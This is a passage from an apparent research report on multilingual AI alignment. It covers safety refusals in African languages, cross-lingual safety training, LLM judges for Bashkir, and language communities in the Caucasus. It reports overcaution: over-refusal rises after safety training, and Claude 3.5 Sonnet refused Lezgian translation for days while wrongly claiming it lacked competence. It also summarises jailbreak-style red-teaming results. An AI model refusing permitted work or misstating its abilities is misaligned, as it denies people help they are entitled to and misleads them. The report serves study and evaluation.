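Their method builds on earlier research into how models refuse. One can treat a model's activations at one layer as a point in space. Take the average point for harmful English requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and the result is an arrow, r_en. Requests that push the activations along this arrow tend to get a refusal. Oppong and colleagues drew the corresponding arrow for each African language, r_ℓ, and asked how much of the English arrow it reproduces:

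$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}$$

The dot means multiplying the arrows' corresponding numbers and adding the products. If the English arrow is (4, 0) and the Twi arrow is (0.3, 2), the retained share is 1.2/16, or 7.5%. The Twi arrow is about half as long as the English one, so the model does distinguish somewhat between harmful and harmless Twi. But the Twi arrow is almost at a right angle to the direction that triggers refusals.

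Real models behave much like this example. The retained share was below 10% in nearly every combination of language and model, and it was slightly negative for Hausa in Llama and Mistral. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, and native speakers who read the outputs also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili. Averaged over the languages and models, the probability that a response would begin with a standard refusal was about 1%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that a model can understand a harmful request without the meaning reaching the part of the computation that produces refusals. In one case they describe, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request.

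For Twi and Amharic, this explanation is harder to distinguish from a failure to understand the requests. The models often produced broken or irrelevant text in those languages, and a model that can't understand a request wouldn't be expected to move along the refusal arrow. Oppong and colleagues point out that literal and culturally adapted versions of the requests gave nearly identical arrows within each language. But both arrows start from the same average of harmless requests, so they would look alike even if the model had recognized little more than the topic. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and larger models may differ.

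They also cite research that found the opposite, a refusal direction common to all the languages examined. The models in that research had safety training in those languages, but these small models had none in the African languages. Both findings could be right, in which case a language might need only a modest amount of safety training before the English mechanism starts to work in it.

### Training in one language and testing in another

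In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this question in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama models that other people had stripped of their tendency to refuse, so any later refusals would come from the new training. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation on their dataset, RefusEU, which pairs each harmful request with a refusal and an unsafe answer. In the table of attack success rates, the "larger" languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

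| Training data | Pairs | 70B model, larger languages | 70B model, smaller languages | 8B model, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6.0% |

English-only training took the bigger model from 68.7% to 9.1% in the smaller languages, so most of the protection carried over. The results varied by language, with 2.1% in Polish and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages nearly closed the gap, but it also used twelve times as much data, which may account for some of the improvement.

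The order was reversed for the 8B model, where English-only training worked better than the full set. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained that model on one language at a time, always with the same number of pairs, and English worked best. The model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. English data also protected Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian speakers better than data in their own languages did. I know of no more direct support for the first view in these experiments.

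After English-only training, however, the 8B model became much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian requests in the same language, with drops of nearly 40%. GPT-OSS, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested as released, almost always refused harmful requests in every language with the same English sentence. That is enough to stop someone who wants a weapon. But the first view also promised the same care for a person who talks of suicide, and one sentence in a language she may not read offers her little care. A test that counts only unsafe answers would miss this problem and give the reply a perfect score.

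All 12 of these languages have plenty of text compared with Bodo. MSafeTemp comes a little closer to covering languages with as little text as Bodo. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small models on safety data in 44 languages and tested them on 60. The 16 languages left out of training, including Georgian, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Irish and Welsh, gained almost as much as the other 44. A small Olmo model's attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, though its over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. A small Llama model's attack success rate fell from 15.9% to 2.0% with hardly any rise in over-refusal, but it got worse at mathematics. A language may therefore not need safety data of its own if the developer trains in enough others. Most of the first view would then hold, but English could not be the only source of safety data.

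Teaching an already aligned model a new language can also weaken its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened even though the new text was harmless. Teams that add a small language to an existing model, as the Basque researchers did, should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Every figure so far depends on a list of harmful requests, and most of these lists were first written in English. Yong and colleagues found that safety research centres on English. Lemofouet and colleagues found that translation is still the main way of making tests for other languages, and that there are far fewer tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Their search covered only work published in English, so it may have missed some local research.

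For some harms, such as help with a chemical weapon, a translated list is enough. Averaged across all the languages, Olmo gave unsafe answers to 14.1% of HarmBench's chemical and biological requests, Llama to 5.5%, Gemma to 1.3% and Qwen3.5 to 0.2%. So some models don't meet even the shared minimum that defenders of the first view could fall back on, while others nearly do.

A list of test requests translated from English can't include a danger that English speakers never face. Lemofouet and colleagues describe tests in Hausa in which GPT-OSS 20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. On MSafeTemp's translated Hausa requests, the same model had an attack success rate of 0.5%. Both results can be true because the attack success rate doesn't cover ordinary questions about whether a product is safe.

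To add local knowledge, Neuwinger and colleagues had a Google model write a "cultural card" for each of 58 of their languages, listing local groups, organisations, historical events and sensitive ideas. A second Google model checked the cards, and the researchers reviewed by hand only those for a few languages they knew. The local references exposed some failures that general ones missed. With the wording held constant, both kinds of reference led to unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that failed did so with both.

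Human raters gave the cards an average of 4.5 out of 5 for cultural fit, but the only Greek rater gave 3.2, and comments mentioned unfamiliar institutions and incoherent scenarios. Nobody checked the cards for Yoruba or Irish in this way, and there is less reason to trust them because Greek is better documented than either language. On the third view, the cards are objectionable even if accurate, since a machine listed the topics a people finds sensitive without anyone asking them, and the resulting requests are now public.

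People who know the place can do this work instead. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, the Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 test queries in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, from 155 experts in various fields. UbuntuGuard, which tests whether models keep to stated policies, covers ten low-resource African languages. One model scored 36.9 out of 100 on it in English and 1.4 in an African-language test. The Nigerian researchers wrote 228 of their 400 requests themselves to fill gaps in existing lists. Stereotypes about ethnic groups were the most common failure in Pidgin, with harmful answers to 44% of requests.

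Local experts also bring their own opinions. The Nigerian scoring guide classes an overly flattering generalisation about an ethnic group as harmful, and many Nigerians might disagree. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, note that an expression can be harmless, or a reclaimed insult, in one community and offensive in another. They warn that filters may remove dialect and the speech of marginalised groups along with the abuse. In a language with little text, a filter that misclassifies an idiom as a slur also removes writing that a model could have learned from.

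None of these lists covers the case of the woman in Assam. Advice to confront her brother isn't toxic or illegal, and no safety test would flag it, but she could lose her family's support if she followed it. If her neighbours would consider that a harm, only they can add it to the lists.

### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody has yet combined the useful parts of these studies. A decisive experiment would give three copies of one current model safety training with the same number of examples. The first copy would be trained only in English, the second in several dozen languages other than the test languages, and the third in the test languages. The test languages should include one with little text, such as Bodo, and one that fewer and fewer children are learning, if its speakers agree to the test.

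Speakers would write the requests, including ordinary questions on which bad advice could hurt someone. They would then mark each answer for whether the model understood, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was any use to someone who reads only that language. To have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 5% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers would need about

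$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

requests that the model understood in each language and version. At a minute an answer, three versions would take one speaker about 21 hours, slightly more than each of the Norwegian annotators worked. A second speaker should mark the same answers, since people disagree about harm.

If the English-trained version matched the others on harm and usefulness, developers could protect speakers of small languages without collecting safety data in those languages. If only the version trained on dozens of other languages matched the one trained on speakers' own examples, English alone would not be enough, but small communities could still avoid having to write down the worst things people say. If the version trained on speakers' own examples did clearly better, especially on the ordinary questions, the first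 view would fail on safety, where it has seemed strongest.

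## Can tests and automatic judges stand in for speakers?

In that experiment, speakers would read every answer. Developers usually rely instead on tests that a computer can mark and on other models as judges. All three views need evidence of how a model behaves in the speakers' language. Without it, a company can't show that it keeps the same standards in Bodo as in English, nobody can tell whether a model trained on speakers' judgements behaves as those speakers wanted, and a community has to accept or refuse a model without knowing what it does.

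Such a test could measure at least four things: fluency, knowledge, safety, and agreement with speakers' values. A high score on one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose the chatbot again tells the woman in Assam to confront her brother. It may write good Bodo, describe inheritance law correctly, and put her in no danger, but most Bodo speakers may still disapprove of giving a sister that advice.

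### Translated tests

The cheapest method is to translate an English test, which lets a developer compare scores on the same questions in two languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to translate seven English collections, mostly of harmful requests and mathematics problems, into 11 languages.

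Safety training interfered with the translation. In a pilot, some harmful requests came back as apparent refusals instead of translations. In the two collections that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the format checks at first, and only four were still missing at the end. But format checks don't detect text in the wrong language, and a later screening of the whole collection found that 1.2% of the items it covered were still in English. Another model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as faithful, though no bilingual speakers confirmed this. All 11 languages, including French, Hindi and Polish, are widely spoken, and AI translates them fairly well. For Kunwinjku, the AI translator would probably be no more reliable than the model being tested.

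Having native speakers take the same test as the models is a good way to find bad translations. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, adapted a short English comprehension test into 11 other languages and gave it to 40 native speakers of each. One item states that John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so unclear questions did not cause the models' errors. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 92% in Catalan, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. Without the human scores, a developer might have blamed the Japanese score on the translation. A small community would struggle to find 40 people for every test, but even five would notice a question that made no sense.

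### Tests that speakers write

Even a perfect translation of an English test contains only the questions that English speakers thought to ask. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday common sense in 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it by hand, and native speakers checked every item. Part of the test is specific to local cultures. The rest has questions that depend less on culture, translated into 131 varieties so that scores can be compared.

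The best models did well overall, but on the translated part their accuracy differed by up to 68% between languages. Those questions were chosen to be fairly neutral between cultures, so a gap that large probably reflects a failure to understand the language as well as unfamiliarity with local customs.

This is the best kind of test for knowledge, but it depends on finding people to write it. The project had two or three researchers per variety on average, and a language without willing researchers would be left out. A commonsense question also needs an answer that everyone accepts. The question of whether a sister should confront her brother has no such answer, so questions like this, where speakers' values matter most, don't make good test items.

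### Dictionaries and grammar pairs

Many languages have a dictionary but no researcher to write test questions. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) used dictionaries to test whether models can translate single words between English and 2,746 languages. Harder tasks give the word in a sentence, which requires some running text in the language, or ask for a whole sentence, which requires existing translations. The table shows how many languages each task covers in some of the relevant families.

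| Family | A member of the family | Single words | Words in a sentence | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | English | 184 | 123 | 73 |
| Nakh-Daghestanian | Avar, in Dagestan | 29 | 10 | 0 |
| Abkhaz-Adyge | Abkhaz | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Kartvelian | Georgian | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gunwinyguan | Kunwinjku | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In languages with both kinds of data, scores on single words correlated closely with the quality of sentence translation, at 0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it. Chang and Bafna therefore suggest the word test as a cheap substitute. That is plausible, but the relationship may be weaker in the 2,500 or so languages without translated sentences, where they couldn't check it.

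The dictionaries also contain errors and gaps. In one published example, the expected Basque translation of "win" is *aurrea hartu*, roughly "to take the lead". A model that answered *irabazi*, the everyday verb, would be marked wrong unless the dictionary also listed it. The test is most useful for identifying models that have almost no ability in a language. Chang and Bafna tested six models that are now old, but the test should still work on new ones.

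*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models' grammar with sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in agreement, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. On the 204 Georgian pairs, models that had been through post-training (the stage that includes alignment) scored between 85% and 98%. On the 40 Abkhaz pairs, they scored between 30% and 75%, but random guessing on so few pairs would usually score between 35% and 65%. Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, has 12 pairs, too few to show anything.

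Chen and Jumelet's more important result is that post-training, the stage that includes alignment, made models' grammar worse. The largest Gemma 3 model lost 7% of its above-chance accuracy in the seven languages with the most web text and 21% in those with the least. So teaching a model to behave well in large languages may make it less fluent in small ones.

Some of the loss may come from the chat format in which Chen and Jumelet scored the trained models, and their group of languages with the least text includes dead ones such as Gothic and Hittite. The loss also doesn't seem inevitable, since TinyAya, a small model that Cohere designed for many languages, lost only 1.4% on average. But a developer who tests grammar only before alignment could miss the loss.

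### Three judges and three speakers of Bashkir

None of these tests can grade a free-form answer to a question nobody foresaw, so developers use an LLM judge or a reward model for that. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they performed significantly worse in other languages than in English. The models did better in languages with more resources and where the test was better translated. The result is a little ambiguous, because a bad translation can make it hard for anyone to recognise the better answer.

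Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, compared automatic judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. They trained six models on Bashkir text and had them write short passages. Three small open models (seven to eight billion parameters) then graded 126 passages from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language. Three native speakers graded a sample of 100 in the same way. Each cell in the table gives the judges' average first, then the speakers'.

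| Model that wrote the text | Grammar | Coherence | Correctness of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2.89 / 2.94 | 2.39 / 3.09 | 2.56 / 3.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.83 / 2.12 | 2.44 / 2.18 | 2.58 / 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 / 1.81 | 2.28 / 1.81 | 2.36 / 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 / 1.48 | 2.16 / 1.39 | 2.56 / 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 / 1.39 | 2.19 / 1.30 | 2.66 / 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 / 1.16 | 1.89 / 1.22 | 2.16 / 1.70 |
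| Correlation, text by text | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the judges ranked the texts exactly as the speakers did, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The judges' rankings matched the speakers' moderately well on grammar and less well on coherence. On correctness, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. The judges' averages also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for the speakers. On correctness, the judges put GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019, above YandexGPT, which the speakers rated best by a wide margin.

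The speakers agreed with each other about as well on correctness as on grammar, so careless rating doesn't explain the weak correlation. But with 100 texts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.35, and the judges scored GPT-2 base only a tenth of a point higher, a difference Arabov and Khaybullina did not test for significance. It is safer to conclude that these judges could barely distinguish good Bashkir from bad than that they favored bad Bashkir.

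Asking the judges to compare two texts instead of grading one helped in some ways. GPT-2 base then won only one of its 38 comparisons. But neither YandexGPT nor Mistral lost any, so the judges must have called a tie every time they compared the two, even though the speakers rated YandexGPT significantly higher than Mistral on all three criteria.

Stronger judges might do much better. GPT-4o agreed closely with native speakers on the CARE questions, but those were in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Arabov and Khaybullina tested only judges with eight billion parameters or fewer, so their study can't show how well a current leading model would grade Bashkir. Their results do show that developers should check a judge against speakers separately for each quality, because a judge that grades grammar well enough to be useful may still be nearly useless on correctness.

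### When the judge trains the model

A mistaken judge does more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns to please it. Suppose a developer had a Bashkir model write eight answers to each prompt, as in the Norwegian experiment, and trained it on the one the judge graded highest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of eight answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the judge's grades correlate with the speakers' at ρ, the answer it picks is better in the speakers' eyes by only

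$$\text{gain} = 1.42\,\rho$$

This comes to 0.66 standard deviations for grammar, 0.47 for coherence and 0.23 for correctness. The figure for correctness is about a sixth of what the speakers could achieve by choosing for themselves. These figures are probably too high, because the correlations come from texts by very different models. It is easier to tell GPT-2 from a model many times its size than to rank eight answers by the same model.

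Random mistakes by a judge would slow training without pushing it in a wrong direction. Consistent mistakes are worse because training teaches the model to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. If a developer rewarded only the judges' grade for correctness, text like GPT-2 base's would get a slightly higher reward than text like YandexGPT's.

A sensible developer would average the three grades, which puts GPT-2 base well behind. But the averages for YandexGPT and Mistral are then almost the same, at 2.61 and 2.62, whereas speakers gave them 3.28 and 2.52. Training with this judge's scores might steer a model away from writing like GPT-2, but could do little to make it write more like YandexGPT than like Mistral. The judge's compressed range of scores matters less, since a developer can rescale it.

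An automatic judge that wrote poor Norwegian was good enough for a model already fluent in the language, but speakers gave the best Bashkir model only 2.94 out of 5 for grammar.

Developers have already used machine judgements to train models for a threatened language. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* describes training Basque models on translated comparisons. GPT-4 had scored the English originals for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so the quality of the Basque could not affect its scores. Sainz and colleagues had visitors to the Basque website judge language quality separately because some of the models did not write good Basque. They also recorded each person's proficiency, so developers can check whether learners and native speakers prefer different models.

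### What nobody has tested

Of the four qualities, fluency is the easiest to test in endangered languages, because a word-list test needs only a dictionary. A knowledge test needs someone to write local questions first. MSafeTemp tests safety in a few endangered languages, including Basque and Welsh, using machine-translated requests.

No endangered language appears to have a dedicated test of whether a model's answers agree with speakers' values. The Basque website comes closest, because its visitors chose the answer with the better content, but those choices also reflect accuracy and detail. So for most of the languages in this report, calling a model "aligned" can at best mean that it can use some words and passed a few translated safety tests.

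Companies describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic, for example, lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5, alongside coding, mathematics and health care. To be useful to an Irish speaker, a card would have to report results for Irish on its own, with separate results for ability and safety. An average over many languages hides the weakest ones, and a model that writes good Irish may still give unsafe answers in it.

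### The smallest honest evaluation

Suppose a language has 5,000 speakers, most of whom also speak a contact language, and the community has agreed to a test. Thirty speakers of different ages and from different villages, at least half of them women, write 100 questions they might ask themselves. Some questions should be about problems where bad advice could hurt someone, such as how to treat a child's fever, and some about family quarrels. The model answers each question in both languages. The organisers mix in ten answers written by a speaker, without marking them as such, for a total of 210 answers.

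Three people judge each answer, listening to it if they don't read the language. At three minutes each, the 630 readings take about 31 hours, or roughly an hour per person. For each answer, they say separately:

- whether the model understood the question;
- whether the language is right;
- whether the answer is true, as far as they know;
- whether it could hurt someone;
- whether they would want a relative to receive it.

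They can also say that no machine should answer the question at all.

If the readers also mark down the speaker's ten answers, the questions may be unclear, or the readers may disagree about what good language is. The answers in the contact language show whether people would be better off using that language. If they would, the developer should tell them. Where the three readers disagree, the developer should publish the disagreement instead of an average, along with how many people took part and where they came from.

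A test this small can expose a bad model, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is good. Even if the readers found nothing harmful in the 100 answers in their own language, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 3%. The developer can have an LLM judge grade the same answers, then use the judge to screen later models only on the points where it agreed with the speakers. The questions should stay private, because a model may train on them once they are online, and a community of 5,000 can't be expected to write another hundred for every new release.

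## Who speaks for a language? Dialects, standards and diasporas in the Caucasus

The organisers of that evaluation must know which villages have speakers of the language before they can recruit 30 speakers from different villages. The second and third views depend on the same knowledge, because a developer can't count speakers' judgements or ask a community's permission without knowing who counts as a speaker or a member. In the Caucasus, the mountainous region between the Black Sea and the Caspian, census officials, schools, linguists and speakers often disagree about who belongs to which language community.

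The Caucasus has more than 50 languages from six families, according to *Abkhaz, Avar, Chechen, and Ossetian hit Google Translate*, an article on the regional news site OC Media. Three of the families are native only to the Caucasus. South Caucasian, or Kartvelian, consists of Georgian, Mingrelian, Svan and Laz. West Caucasian includes Abkhaz and Circassian. East Caucasian includes Chechen, Avar, Dargwa and Lezgian, and most of its languages come from Dagestan, a Russian republic on the Caspian. Daniel and Lander (2011) report in *The Caucasian languages* that linguists have largely abandoned the idea that all three families are related.

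### Andi at home, Avar on paper

A child in the Dagestani village of Andi may grow up speaking Andi, but the school subject called "mother tongue" is Avar, a related but separate language. Koryakov and Verhees (2021), in *Linguistic geography of East Caucasian languages*, trace this to the 1930s, when the Soviet authorities began classing speakers of the small Andic and Tsezic languages (usually counted as 13) as ethnic Avars. Dagestan's schools teach the languages that have an official alphabet, and children who speak any other language are taught the language of the ethnic group they officially belong to.

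The census followed the same classification. In the village of Archib, whose language, Archi, belongs to a different branch again, the 1926 census found 126 Archi. In 2010 it found 195 Avars, of whom 167 gave Avar as their native language and 27 gave Archi. In another village, Nizhnee Gakvari, the 2010 figures show only native speakers of Avar, although Koryakov and Verhees know that people there still speak Chamalal. (Even these numbers are approximate. Multidagestan's *Dagestan census data* warns that the 2010 figures are off by up to five people, a deliberate change to protect privacy.)

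*Создание письменности для миноритарных дагестанских этносов* (Ataev, Ibragimova and Magomedkhanov 2026), a study of whether to create alphabets for Dagestan's minority languages, lists 14 that have no official one. In the 2020 census, about 93,000 people named one of the 14 as their native language. Andi had the most, with 21,150, and Hinuq the fewest, with 635. Archi had 1,712. Koryakov and Verhees think that earlier increases in the figures for the Andic languages came from campaigns by speakers, so the census partly measures how well those campaigns worked.

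In *Социолингвистическая ситуация в исконном ареале распространения андийских языков*, a survey of the districts where people speak Andic languages, Magomedov and Magomedova (2021) disagree that the Andi are a separate people whom officials mislabelled as Avars. They write that speakers of Andic languages have always called themselves Avars when away from home, share much of their history with the Avars, and traditionally used Avar with their neighbours. The Andi feel distinct, but the Bagvalal, another Andic group, don't much mind what they are called.

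Both accounts can be right if identity in Dagestan is layered, as Koryakov and Verhees describe it. People name their village when they are near home, their larger ethnic group elsewhere in Dagestan, and Dagestan itself when they are outside it. A recruitment form with one box for "language or people" would record whichever layer seemed relevant to the person filling it in.

Avar is also losing its old role. Magomedov and Magomedova report that many young people in these villages understand Avar but can't speak it freely, and switch to Russian with outsiders. They also report that preschool children increasingly speak Russian to each other, but Ataev and colleagues say preschoolers speak almost only their home language. Both teams include researchers from the same institute in Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital, so even local specialists disagree about what young children speak.

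### One Dargwa or fifteen

Dargwa, a group of varieties in central Dagestan, has one literary standard, based on the Akusha dialect. The 1926 census listed two of the other varieties, Kubachi and Kaitag, separately, but officials later merged them into Dargwa. Since 2002, Koryakov and his co-authors have counted 11 Dargwic languages, then 18, then 13, and most recently 15.

Such counts are based on a list of 100 basic words. Two varieties count as dialects of one language if they share words of common origin for 91 or more of them, and as two languages if they share 90 or fewer, so a single word can decide the classification. The total fell when linguists got better data on varieties they already knew, and rose again when they recorded villages nobody had documented before.

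Under the second view, this affects how much influence people get. If a developer gives every language equal weight, speakers of Dargwa get one share under the official list and 15 under Koryakov's. Some speakers of Kubachi and Kaitag want recognition as separate languages, and Ataev and colleagues fear that new alphabets for other small languages would lead to conflict over such claims. Mehweb, the variety of one village, is Dargwic, but the authorities class its speakers as Avars. A Dargwa committee and an Avar committee could both claim to represent them, or each could leave that to the other.

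### Speakers who write in another language

Mingrelian and Svan speakers in western Georgia generally go to school and write in Georgian, and most regard themselves as Georgians. Their languages are related to Georgian but not mutually intelligible with it. OC Media lists Svan among the region's endangered languages, which often lack official status or a literary tradition.

Their position differs from that of the Andi because Georgian is the language of a state and most of these speakers read it easily. Many of them may want only a chatbot that answers well in Georgian. But anyone who collects typed judgements will record Mingrelian speakers as Georgian speakers, and cannot then tell whether Mingrelian speakers judge differently.

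Some Mingrelian speakers might welcome being asked for judgements in Mingrelian as recognition, while others might see it as an attempt to set them apart from other Georgians. A developer can find out how speakers feel only by asking them, preferably aloud and in both Mingrelian and Georgian.

### Circassian without a single centre

Circassian has two literary standards. OC Media reports that 633,000 people in Russia spoke the language at the 2002 census. Most use the eastern standard, Kabardian, which is official in Kabardino-Balkaria and Karachayevo-Cherkessia. The western one, Adyghe, is official in Adygea. A Circassian education official told OC Media that the two standards arose in the Soviet period, after the authorities divided the Circassians among three territories. A conference he helped organise called for a joint working group and common textbooks.

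The largest Circassian population may be in Turkey, where estimates run from 2.5 to 3 million people. The Russian Empire drove most Circassians into the Ottoman Empire in the 19th century. Nobody knows how many Circassians in Turkey speak the language, because Turkey stopped recording mother tongues in its census after 1985. In Rising Voices' *Activist Emre Pshigusa talks about his work revitalizing the Circassian-Kabardian language* (2022), Pshigusa says that countries such as Turkey see mother-tongue education as a threat, and that learners lack teaching materials.

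The vocabulary has diverged too. According to the encyclopedia article *Adyghe language*, speakers abroad often use Arabic or Turkish loanwords where the literary language uses Russian ones. Circassians also disagree about which alphabet to use. *Governor of Kabardino-Balkaria Calls for Unified Alphabet for All Circassians* notes that many activists outside Russia want a Latin alphabet, while Circassians in the North Caucasus write in Cyrillic.

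On the second view, the answer depends on whether the developer counts only people who speak Circassian or everyone who is Circassian, since including non-speakers could shift the majority from Russia to Turkey. On the third view, the developer would need permission from "the Circassians", but no organization could give it on behalf of Circassians in both Nalchik and Istanbul.

### Whose words are in the data?

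Researchers have begun to build language tools for the Caucasus. The table shows whose words some of the new datasets contain.

| Language | Material | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lezgian | 30,000 translated sentence pairs; 842,000 sentences in Lezgian only | Bible, Quran and an encyclopedia of one district; a newspaper |
| Chechen | 171,000 pairs, many of them single words | Dictionaries (57%), Quran (22%), Bible (17%), other (about 4%) |
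| Archi | 45 minutes of training speech | Two trained women reading aloud |
| Rutul | 75 minutes of training speech | About 15 adults talking, in the variety of one village, Kina |

Asvarov and Grabovoy (2024), in *Neural machine translation system for Lezgian, Russian and Azerbaijani languages*, show that a translation system trained only on scripture learns little about how a language's speakers describe other subjects, such as a town. When they trained their system to translate between Lezgian and Russian using only scripture, it scored 41.8 on passages from the Quran and 6.5 on an encyclopedia, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Adding encyclopedia text to the training raised the second score to 21.4. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the Russian encyclopedia text used for both training and testing was itself machine-translated.

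Asvarov and Grabovoy also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now long out of date. It translated 100 sentences out of Lezgian well, but over many days it refused to translate the file into Lezgian, giving lack of competence as the reason, although it had already translated a few single sentences into Lezgian without trouble. They blame Anthropic's safety guidelines, but their only evidence is the refusals. A community exercising its right of refusal might ask for similar behaviour, but no Lezgian body had done so, and Asvarov, one of the people refused, is a native speaker.

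In *The first open machine translation system for the Chechen language*, Umishov and Grigorian (2025) asked four native speakers to grade translations without knowing which system had made them. For translations into Chechen, the speakers gave the new system 3.9 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.6, although an automatic measure had ranked Google higher. Each speaker graded only 20 sentences per system, so a larger sample could easily change the order.

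The speech datasets are narrower still. In *Hard to Be Heard*, Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026) trained several systems to transcribe spoken Archi and Rutul. The best had a word error rate of 40% on Archi and 70% on Rutul. The Archi recordings were of two people reading carefully, so the 40% figure doesn't show how well the system would transcribe an old man talking outdoors. A speech-based chatbot built on this system might work for people who sound like those two readers and fail for their neighbours.

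Web text could supply far more material if developers could tell which language it was in. Most of the region's Cyrillic alphabets use a letter called the palochka, a plain vertical stroke, which people often replace with a similar character that is easier to type. In *Confusable characters as endangered language markers*, a study for Google, Benton and Kirov (2026) tested whether these substitutions could help to find text in these languages, and whether correcting them improved automatic language identification. The correction seemed to uncover much more text in some languages and to lose some in others, but when people checked, only 41% of the apparent gains and 46% of the apparent losses were real.

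Such errors can make small languages disappear from the data altogether. Speakers of the 14 languages without official alphabets write in social media groups, poems and a few newspapers, mostly using Avar letters. If software labels an Andi post as Avar, the post will become Avar training data for a future model, and nobody will count it as evidence that the Andi write their own language.

Google Translate added Abkhaz, Avar and Chechen in 2024, along with Ossetian, an Iranian language of the region. Google says it prioritizes the most commonly used varieties of each language. This is sensible for a service that offers one option per language, but people who speak a less common variety of Avar may find that the translations differ noticeably from their own speech.

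None of these projects collected preference data or red-teamed a model. MSafeTemp, the 60-language safety test, includes Georgian and Armenian, but no comparable work seems to be publicly available for Avar, Andi, Dargwa, Lezgian, Chechen, Circassian, Mingrelian or Svan, though some may exist in private or have gone unnoticed. Even for Georgian, published tests mostly cover the standard language. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) contains 370 tests, all on case endings.

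### Five hundred judgements "in Avar"

Suppose a developer starts with Avar and orders 500 judgements. One question is how to refuse an uncle who wants to borrow money. Answer A, in textbook Avar, is to tell him plainly. Answer B is to ask an older relative to speak to him, and it includes words that people use at home but schoolbooks avoid.

The developer could recruit four kinds of judges. Nobody appears to have compared them, so the table gives informed guesses about what a model would learn from each.

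| Judges | Vocabulary | Forms of address | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers of standard Avar | Literary words; local ones lose marks as mistakes | Those in schoolbooks | What a teacher thinks proper to tell the young |
| Villagers who speak Andi at home | Simple Avar; rare literary words lose marks | Andi habits carried into Avar | Those of a few highland villages |
| Diaspora volunteers | Older words, with Turkish or Arabic loans | Family usage, perhaps with Turkish habits | Those of families living under another state |
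| Bilingual crowdworkers | Many Russian loans | Perhaps Russian's formal and informal "you", whether or not other Avars make that distinction | Those of young people in towns and online |

Teachers would give the most consistent answers about spelling and grammar. But literary Avar is based on the northern dialects, so teachers could mark ordinary words from other dialects as wrong. Teachers are also usually state employees, which may make them careful about what they endorse.

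The Andi-speaking villagers are the hardest case. Younger villagers may understand both answers without being able to improve either. Most older people learned Avar to talk to outsiders, but Magomedov and Magomedova mention that women who never left their village did not. A test in Avar would exclude these women without the developer noticing. Villagers who think of themselves as Avars have a good claim to take part, but the result will be wrong if the developer counts their choices as evidence of how native Avar speakers talk.

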